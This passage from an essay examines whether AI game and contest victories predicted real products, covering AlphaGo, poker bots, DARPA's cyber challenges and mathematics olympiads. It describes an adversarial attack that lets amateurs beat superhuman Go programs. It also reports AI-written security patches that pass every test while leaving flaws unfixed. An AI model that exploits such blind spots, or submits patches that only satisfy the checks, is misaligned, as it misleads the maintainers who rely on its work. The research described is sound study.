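IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies for its Watson Health division. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analysis products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

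Machines that answer general questions later reached the public by a different route. Apple launched its voice assistant Siri eight months after the match, and Google began showing direct answers to many factual searches over the next few years. The first product that could take almost any question in ordinary language was OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, more than 11 years after Watson's win. It used a single neural network trained to predict text, whereas Watson had used a chain of hand-built search and scoring programs. Chatbots now often search for relevant pages before they write an answer, which was part of Watson's approach. The early ChatGPT did not withhold answers when its confidence was low, as Watson had, and it often stated falsehoods fluently, but people still adopted it.

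### AlphaGo and the date of its victory

Go was much harder for computers than chess because it has far more possible moves and it is difficult to write down rules for judging who is ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo used two neural networks. A policy network picked out a few promising moves, and a value network estimated each side's chance of winning from a position. A search program then concentrated on the lines of play that the networks rated highly. DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. AlphaGo played against itself and became more likely to choose moves that had led to wins.

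In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in private formal games, though he won two of five faster, informal games. When DeepMind announced this in January 2016, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) considered AlphaGo a greater advance in method than Deep Blue and thought superhuman Go was within reach. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 two months later.

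Many people said the victory had come ten years early, a view that Krier and Wang's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* still cites. Its best-known source is Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone and in 2014 guessed that beating a top professional might take another decade. Nobody had surveyed experts properly, and some disagreed with Coulom. Michael Bowling, whose group built poker programs at the University of Alberta, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from past progress and predicted 2015, one year too early. Progress then slowed, so he would probably have chosen a later date if he had done the same in 2014.

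Ratings give a rough estimate of how early AlphaGo was. Strong amateurs have grades called dan, each worth about one extra stone at the start of a game, and computer-go.info treats a top professional as roughly a 9-dan amateur. In January 2016 the best programs other than AlphaGo were playing at about 5 to 7 dan on a public server. If they had gained one dan a year, they would have needed another two to four years to reach that level, which makes AlphaGo early, but not by a decade. Those programs had also just improved quickly by adding neural networks.

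Computing power explains part of the gap. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo rated about 2,200 on its smallest setup and more than 3,100 on its largest, which had 280 graphics processors. Crazy Stone rated about 1,930 on the same scale. Most of AlphaGo's lead therefore appeared only with far more hardware than any earlier Go program had used. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two.

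The result required both the networks and the hardware. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power hardly helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, until a new search method could make use of it. A broader study, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware in the areas it covered, so hardware had supplied between half and two-thirds of the combined gain.

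OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that the computing used in prominent training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, and the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind published in October 2017. That is a doubling every three to four months. AlphaGo looks less like an outlier on this curve, but a forecaster in 2015 could not have used the curve to predict that someone would spend so much, because OpenAI published it in 2018 and drew it partly from DeepMind's Go programs.

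The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* on Issa Rice's wiki, draws a different lesson. He argues that AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength, so steady progress in the ingredients doesn't guarantee steady progress in the result. The wiki also raises the question of whether strength jumped inside DeepMind too or rose smoothly from one version to the next, which outsiders can't answer. Yudkowsky is right that a graph of Go ratings would have misled people. But the jump was equal to only a few years of progress, and it came when a wealthy company took up a problem that small teams had been working on.

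AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play from that year, partly because a version from October won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo for people to play against. Volunteers rebuilt it from the published papers as Leela Zero, a free program that appeared in late 2017 and was stronger than most professionals within a year. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points to research showing that professionals' own play began to improve only about 18 months after the Seoul match, around the time Leela Zero came out and they had a program they could study.

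### Poker: Libratus and Pluribus

Poker players can't see one another's cards, so a program has to bluff and avoid becoming predictable. Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon built Libratus for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount. It began with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays itself billions of times. For each decision, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than what it actually did. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If calling has a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding less than zero, it calls three times in four and raises once in four. When both players do this, the average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

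In January 2017 Libratus played four leading specialists at poker for 20 days in a Pittsburgh casino. The organisers dealt matching hands, so that cards that favoured the program at one table favoured a human at another. Over 120,000 hands Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per 100 hands, a margin very unlikely to be luck. Each night it also worked out better replies to bets the players had used to find its weak spots. Less than two years earlier, the same laboratory's previous program had lost by about nine big blinds per 100 hands to four professionals, two of whom also played Libratus. By the time of the Libratus match, the University of Alberta had its own strong program, which the university's paper *Deep Blue C:\* calls the first to outplay professionals at the same game.

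Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm announced in July 2019, played against five people at once. It won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. This is weaker evidence than the Libratus result because a true margin close to zero would still fit the data. Pluribus also came out ahead in a second test, in which one professional played against five copies of the program. It needed only two processors during play, and its training would have cost about $150 at cloud prices.

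Neither program went on sale, and the researchers kept the Pluribus code private for fear of online cheating. Serious players already had commercial "solvers" that calculated near-perfect play in simplified situations. Sandholm started companies to apply his laboratory's methods to business and defence, and one won a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 million. The public record doesn't show how useful that work has been.

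### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Developers of video-game programs had to decide how much of the game to include. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one "hero". In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in San Francisco. Both teams chose from 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, and the rules excluded some items that let a player control several units. The program received the state of the game as numbers, so it did not have to interpret the screen. It had learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years.

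OpenAI then took the unusual step of letting the public play against the program online for four days. The program won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Only 29 teams won those 42 games, so some had found a way to beat it more than once. The two games against OG were too few to reveal this. However, the public games had the same restrictions as the OG match, and OpenAI ended the project without training a version for the full game.

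DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an army while seeing only part of the map. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. The games used one map and one of the game's three races, and AlphaStar could see everything visible to its own units without moving a camera. It also gave commands in bursts that no person could match. MaNa won a live game in January 2019 against a version that had to move the camera.

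Korzekwa (2020), in a history of StarCraft programs, gives 2018 as the year machines became superhuman, while acknowledging that AlphaStar's ranking depends on how fast it is allowed to give commands. That date looks too early. In 2019, a later version played anonymously on the public ladder, with a camera view, limits on its speed and all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This was a fairer test than the first matches, but the result did not make AlphaStar the best player in the world.

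More than seven years later, players still can't buy or download either program as an opponent. The two companies had reached the level of play they wanted to show, and a game studio gains little from a computer opponent that nearly always wins and is expensive to train.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

By 2022 the free Go program KataGo was far stronger than any professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained a second program solely to beat it. That program, which amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

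In the attack, the player lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, though a moderately skilled person would notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. The attack also sometimes worked on other Go programs built on AlphaGo's methods.

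Gailly's win over HandTalk in 1998 had also come from studying a program's weaknesses, but HandTalk was a weak player. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself. It had learned to beat opponents who played much as it did, and they rarely built such rings. The researchers later tested three defences, including extra training on positions from the attack. The defences stopped the original attacker, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea.

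A flaw like this matters little to someone using KataGo to study, but it would matter a great deal in a program that approves loans or guards a network, where people have a reason to search for a strategy that defeats it. A match against a champion is a poor way to find such a flaw, because the champion plays only a handful of games and usually tries to play good moves.

### Strength, products and general methods

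| Victory | Did similar ability reach ordinary users? | Lag | Uses outside the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes, in software for ordinary computers | About 9 years | Claimed by IBM, without figures |
| Watson, 2011 | Yes, in chatbots built another way | About 11 years | Medical products that largely failed |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes, in free programs | About 2 years | Later programs that used its methods |
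| Libratus, 2017 | Partly, in solvers that were on sale before the match | None for simplified play | Small defence and business contracts |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | No | More than 7 years | Experience with large-scale training |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | No | More than 7 years | None known |

In chess and Go, the victories reliably signaled that strong programs would soon be cheap. Both games have fixed rules, and enthusiasts were willing to build and improve the software. The video games had no free programs of similar strength, partly because such programs need much more computing.

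The winning machines have a poor record of leading to successful products. Watson is the only one whose maker built a large business around it, and the medical part of that business failed.

The victories differ most in how widely their methods applied. Deep Blue's chips and chess knowledge led to nothing outside chess, but DeepMind extended AlphaGo's approach to other problems. In December 2017 it announced AlphaZero, which received only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and learned to beat the leading program at each. AlphaDev, a relative of AlphaZero, found shorter routines for sorting small lists, which programmers added to a widely used C++ library in 2022. DeepMind also built AlphaFold, but that system used neither self-play nor a game-style search, so its success is weak evidence for AlphaGo's methods.

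Through the Dota 2 work, OpenAI's engineers also learned to run proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, on thousands of processors. OpenAI had published the algorithm in 2017 and later used it to train ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, though it might well have done so without Dota 2.

Developers of language models have adopted only some of the methods that worked in games. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with answers a computer could check, much as a Go program learns from whether it won. DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaGo's but abandoned it. There are far more ways to continue a written argument than there are moves in a Go position, which allows a few hundred at most, and the researchers could not train a network to judge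 well enough which partial answers were promising.

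## Did the cyber-defence challenges foretell automated bug-finding?

DARPA has held two contests for systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The first ended in 2016 and gave little idea of when machines could do this for ordinary software. The second ended in August 2025, seven months before the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its general-purpose models had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

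A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that could let an attacker steal data or take control of a computer. Looking for such flaws suits machines because a computer can often check the answer, as with the problems on which DeepSeek trained R1. If an input makes the program crash every time, the mistake is real. A repair, or patch, is harder to check because it has to remove the mistake without changing anything that users rely on.

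### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 American teams registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. The organisers sent each finalist's machine specially written programs that no contestant had seen. Each machine had to patch its own copies and prove that its rivals' copies still had flaws.

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, lists DECREE's limits. Programs could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, compared with more than 300 on Linux, and they could not share memory or run several threads. These limits made the programs much easier to analyse, but they also meant that nobody could simply run the winning system on a web browser.

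In each round, a machine's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed or broke the program. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the machine proved flaws in more of its rivals' copies. A perfect machine would therefore earn 400 points per program. A machine that did nothing would earn 200, or 100 if a rival proved a flaw in its copy.

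In *The Only Winning Move* (2016), the security researcher fuzyll calculated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and come third, winning $750,000. The actual winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 and earned $2 million for the company ForAllSecure, although it did nothing for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly. Mayhem led the idle machine by about 11,700 points after 30 rounds and by about 11,500 at the end. The calculation may overstate the idle machine's score, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against its unpatched ones. Still, a careless patch could easily lose more points than it saved. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) writes that if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, his team's machine might do better to leave the flawed original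 running.

Mayhem found 67% of its flaws by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. It found the rest by symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a chosen part of the program. Symbolic execution often reached a promising part of the code and passed it to the fuzzer.

The next day Mayhem entered the yearly contest for human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference. DARPA (2016) reports that Mike Walker, who ran its challenge, predicted that any finish except last "would be shocking". Mayhem finished last of 15 with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners. The organisers, LegitBS (2016), noted that it had been ahead of some human teams many times during the game. The narrow gap between Mayhem and the next team is hard to interpret, because the human contest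 borrowed DARPA's format that year and may also have rewarded teams for leaving programs alone.

Fuzzing did become routine. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016 (Kim, Han et al., *ATLANTIS*, 2025). But fuzzing was much older than the contest, and people still had to write the patches. DARPA didn't test systems that both found and patched vulnerabilities in real software until eight years after the contest.

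### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023, and the health research agency ARPA-H joined as a sponsor the next year. Entrants could now use language models, and the companies that made the models donated credits. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven, each given $2 million to continue.

For the scored final in 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that no language model could have seen the answers in training. The systems had 12 hours for tasks that covered a whole project and six hours for tasks that covered a recent change to the code. The final lasted about 143 hours with no human help, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

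Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws, so early reports gave the discovery rate as 77%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now has the corrected total. In one place the announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

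No single system did this well. The winner, Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, found 43 of the planted flaws, or 68%. The improvement since the semifinal, when the teams found 37% and patched 25%, is also hard to read as a trend because the rules changed. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn points for patching it.

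The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 soon after the final, with patches for 11, and a later study counted 25, with patches for 12. Every team found at least one. These flaws are the best evidence that the systems could do more than find the ones the organisers had planted.

DARPA reported an average of 45 minutes per patch and about $152 per task. In DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), an agency official described the $152 as the cost per successful task, which would be a different quantity. Under either definition, the figure appears to exclude the two years of engineering that went into the systems.

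### How the scoring favoured patches

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof that a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| Working patch | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on someone else's report of a possible flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A patch was worth three times as much as a proof because it saves a developer more work. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest, said many efforts to automate discovery already existed and that the gap was in patches. The value of proofs, patches and verdicts fell over time, reaching half at the deadline.

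The organisers also multiplied each task's total by a factor for accuracy. The reductions they describe fit the formula

*A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy the reduction is negligible. At 50% it is 6%, and at 40% it is 13%. This was a mild penalty, but it decided second place. The company Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty, lost 16.3 of them, and finished 8.7 behind. Third place paid $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

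### What the scores measured

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers had competed for Team Atlanta and others had organised the contest, so they were not neutral, but they had records that outsiders lacked. They concluded that most of the difference in scores came from how well the systems kept running.

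| Team | Score | Planted flaws found | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | Failed without warning on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | Stalled after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | Stalled after the fourth phase; many wrong patches |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | Many wrong patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | Wrong budget setting and other faults |
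| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | Submission fault lost most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | Main scheduling computer ran out of memory |

The sixth-placed team found only two fewer planted flaws than the winner, so anyone who used the ranking to choose a method for finding flaws would have passed over one of the two best systems. The stalls at Trail of Bits and Theori were probably caused by a lack of disk space. Wireshark needed about a terabyte once the systems had prepared it for testing, and a system that did not manage its disk carefully could crash.

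The evidence supports only "probable", because each team chose which of its records to send to the organisers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a low score could mean a weak technique, a poor strategy or a system that had stopped working, and that it is often impossible to tell which from the logs. A high score is more informative, since a system that didn't work could not have earned it. Carney similarly said that the scoreboard was accurate about the contest but not about what the systems could do.

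Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the tasks were by running ordinary fuzzing three times on each of the 63 planted flaws, for up to six hours per run. Fuzzing found 34 of them, with a success rate of 75% for C programs but only 17% for Java programs, whose inputs usually have to follow stricter formats. A simple AI agent from Team Atlanta's system correctly patched 31 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, correctly patched 33. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied these standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

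This makes the headline figure of 86% less impressive, though the systems did find 22 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed, about two-fifths of their total. For 15 of these, the task included a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Zhang and colleagues credit most of the advantage over fuzzing to language models, which could work out from the code what kind of input a program would accept. They didn't test the systems without the models, so that share is an estimate. Longer or better fuzzing might also have found some of the 22.

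A more serious problem was that many patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong. Experts judged this to be true of 38% of the passing patches from Claude Code and 46% of those from the simple agent. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by ending an infinite loop after a fixed number of iterations. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Among the contest systems, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish had no wrong patches, probably because it filtered them strictly and submitted few.

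### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6 found the Firefox flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of the 22 as high severity. The model had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it was already finding thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and open-source groups to help them secure their software. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

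Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding software flaws from exploiting them. On about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can show that a known flaw is usable in an attack, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Severe flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

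The results for curl support this doubt. Its developers had already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one new low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

By 9 November the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had 93,450 new entries for the year. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could attribute only 442 of them, or 0.5%, to Anthropic. The count understates the model's contribution because it omits flaws that partner companies found and fixed in their own products without naming Anthropic. Even so, one company's model can't be the direct source of most of the surge.

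### The shortage of fixes

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to the people who maintain open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws in May, 97 of which had known patches. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without one had tripled to about 4,500. Some of those reports were recent, so the maintainers had had little time to respond.

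VulnCheck counts far fewer fixes, 217, against 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked both numbers. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, even if they never answered the report. Most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94% valid, but that rate may not hold for the rest. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a commercial reason to be critical. By either count of fixes, Anthropic had found far more flaws than maintainers had fixed.

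Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck, and it lacked the capacity to report all the flaws it had confirmed. In October it began offering open-source projects a scanning service, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, which left the checking to the maintainers. Some complained that the reports exaggerated the flaws' severity.

### How much the contests foresaw

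The 2025 final was a good forecast of capability, but only a few months ahead. Its systems found real flaws in widely used software, and within seven months Mozilla was shipping fixes for flaws that a commercially available model had found. After the 2016 final, comparable work on real software took about nine to ten years to appear. The finals have predicted automatic patching less well. At Mozilla, one of the best-documented cases, people still decide what to patch, so the lag between the 2025 final and unattended repair is already more than a year.

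The contests were a less accurate guide to how automated bug-finding would be done. Mayhem relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution, and a DARPA official recalled that many entrants in 2023 expected such traditional tools to win again. By 2025 all seven finalists used language models, which was the right direction, but most had built complex systems around them. Shellphish built 53 components, and Team Atlanta used eight patching agents alongside several fuzzers. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, told The Record that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go" (*DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition*, 2025).

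Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic (2026) attributes its skill to its ability with code. An earlier hint of this came from the contest results, in which Claude Code, which was not designed for security work, matched a specialised patching agent on the planted flaws. Kim may still be partly right, since Zhang and colleagues argue that models make fewer mistakes when other tools check their work. Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it can prove a flaw is real, which the contest had also rewarded.

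DARPA's clearest success was foreseeing the bottleneck in patching flaws and screening out wrong reports. Its contest awarded more points for patches than for discoveries and deducted points for wrong submissions, a year before maintainers were short of time for both. But the contest left out the maintainers, who caused the delay in practice. Its systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, and the organisers judged the patches themselves after the final. In ordinary use, maintainers, many of them volunteers, must judge the patches and support them afterwards.

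The contest's accuracy penalty was also far too light to reflect the time maintainers spend reviewing reports. By VulnCheck's count, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine still to assess. Even if all nine prove valid, the scanner's accuracy would be 44%, and the contest would have deducted only about 10% of the points for that. In late October curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity because it was receiving so many from all sources.

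A well-staffed project can keep up with the flaws AI finds. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in one Firefox release, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. The shortage of fixes in 2026 therefore depended on the software's maintainers as well as the quality of the AI systems, and neither contest measured maintainers' capacity to fix flaws.

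## Do today's mathematics, coding and reasoning contests track released models?

AI contest results in mathematics and programming now appear at about the same time as products of similar ability, but they are a much poorer guide to how much finished work people get out of those products. In July 2024, the best AI entry on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems took up to three days on a single problem, and the public could not use it. In 2026, an investor ran that year's problems through four leading models himself and reported that all four got full marks.

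### Three years of olympiad results

The IMO gives students two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, so people first had to translate the problems by hand. The programmer Simon Willison recalls that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the proofs by the olympiad's rules and awarded 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

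Google and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 points in 2025, exactly the gold threshold. This time the models read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit, without tools or internet access. OpenAI tried the problems after its model did well on related tasks, and it arranged its own grading. It announced its score before Google did, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Both companies published their solutions, but not how much computing they used.

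Google DeepMind (2025) said it was in the first group of companies whose results the coordinators had graded and certified. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post from that year's contest, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators to check some proofs is different from using a channel that all the officials endorse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, an online discussion, notes that the olympiad publishes a student's mark even when it is zero, whereas a company can withhold a bad result, much as Tao had warned. This is a good reason not to treat the announced scores as a survey of the whole industry, but it doesn't cast doubt on the two sets of proofs, which anyone could read.

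The first perfect scores came at the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) both announced 42 points out of 42. According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report, companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had a time limit for returning their answers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that it had sent its solutions to the olympiad's organisers for grading. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu with being first. The agency's report gives no such grading details for Huawei and no computing figures for either company.

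Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The gold threshold was 29 points, six lower than the year before, so the exam was not unusually easy.

The investor, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and said that all four scored 42. His test was informal, but others found much the same. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool company Cline, describes a trial of eight models with blind grading. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, scored 30 points for 12 cents' worth of computing.

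### AtCoder, lost in 2025 and won in 2026

AtCoder is a Japanese company that runs programming competitions, and its World Tour Finals bring together about a dozen of the best competitors in each of two divisions. In the heuristic division, contestants write programs to score as high as they can on a task with no known perfect answer. The algorithm division sets exact problems, which a program must always solve correctly and quickly.

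In July 2025 OpenAI entered an unreleased model in the heuristic final. It worked alone for ten hours under the same conditions as the human finalists and led for most of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it and won narrowly. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm division that year.

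In 2026 OpenAI won both the heuristic and algorithm finals at AtCoder. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to suit people, but Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the model's score. In the algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

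People and the system struggled with different problems. No human solved problem C, which the system finished quickly. The system was stuck on problem D for about three hours, though at least one person solved it. Two hours into the contest, the system had failed several times at both D and E, which observers thought were exceptionally difficult even for AtCoder. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the company could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier.

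OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder provided the problems and scoring. Minaiev described the system as a model with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computing during the contest. He called the model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week. The system had no internet access. The Decoder gives no figure for the extra computing.

That missing figure matters for judging what a subscriber could do with the released model. If a model solves a problem in only 5% of independent attempts, but can recognise a correct solution by testing it, it has a 95% chance of solving the problem within sixty attempts. The same model could therefore look very different in a contest than when a subscriber uses it.

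### How the lag shrank

| Event | Result | When people could use a comparable model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, July 2024 | 28 points, over several days | Between July and November 2025 | 12 to 16 months |
| IMO, July 2025 | 35 points | November 2025 | About 4 months |
| University programming finals, September 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | GPT-5, already on sale, solved 11 | None for 11 problems |
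| AtCoder finals, 2026 | First in both divisions | The same week, without the extra computing | Days |
| IMO, July 2026 | 42 points | Already available | None |

The first two lags depend on how much help a released model is allowed. *MathArena* (2025) tested public models on new competitions soon after they took place, before the answers could enter training data. All the models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad (fewer than 17 points), too low for a bronze medal. By this measure, no public model was as good as AlphaProof had been a year earlier. But within days of the olympiad, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model. They had it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, and at first gave it small hints on two problems. In November, DeepSeek released a downloadable model that solved five of the six.

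OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals for university teams. GPT-5, released about a month earlier, solved eleven, as many as the best human team. An unreleased model solved the remaining problem on its ninth submission.

At the International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the IMO, OpenAI rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. The mathematics and programming results therefore improved together, and through similar methods. In 2024 Google needed systems built for mathematics, but OpenAI says it did not train its 2025 and 2026 contest systems for those competitions, and its entry for the university finals was a group of general reasoning models. A company that enters a general model has less work to do before it can sell one, which probably explains much of the shorter lag.

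The lags in the table end when people could use a model, which is earlier than deployment.

### First Proof and a verdict that soon dated

Olympiad problems have short solutions that their authors already know, and students train on thousands of similar problems. First Proof is a series of tests that mathematicians designed to see whether AI systems can do something closer to research. The organisers collect problems that mathematicians have encountered and solved in their own work but not yet published.

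The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. Anyone could try the ten problems, and nobody officially graded the answers. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an unreleased OpenAI model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI at first thought six of the proofs were probably right, then withdrew one after outside mathematicians looked at it.

In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test for *First Proof Second Batch* themselves. They accepted only systems built on models the public could use, gave each system 24 hours and one attempt, and published the logs. Thirty specialists graded the answers much as a journal would, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make without a second review.

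The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper that made it easy. The models solved none of the ten problems that remained. This screening sensibly kept out problems with ready-made answers, but it also made the test harder for AI than a random sample of research problems.

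| Batch | System | Passed, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used directly | 5 | $117 |
| June 2026 | UCLA's system | 5 | $4,799 |
| June 2026 | Princeton's system | 1 | $1,014 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
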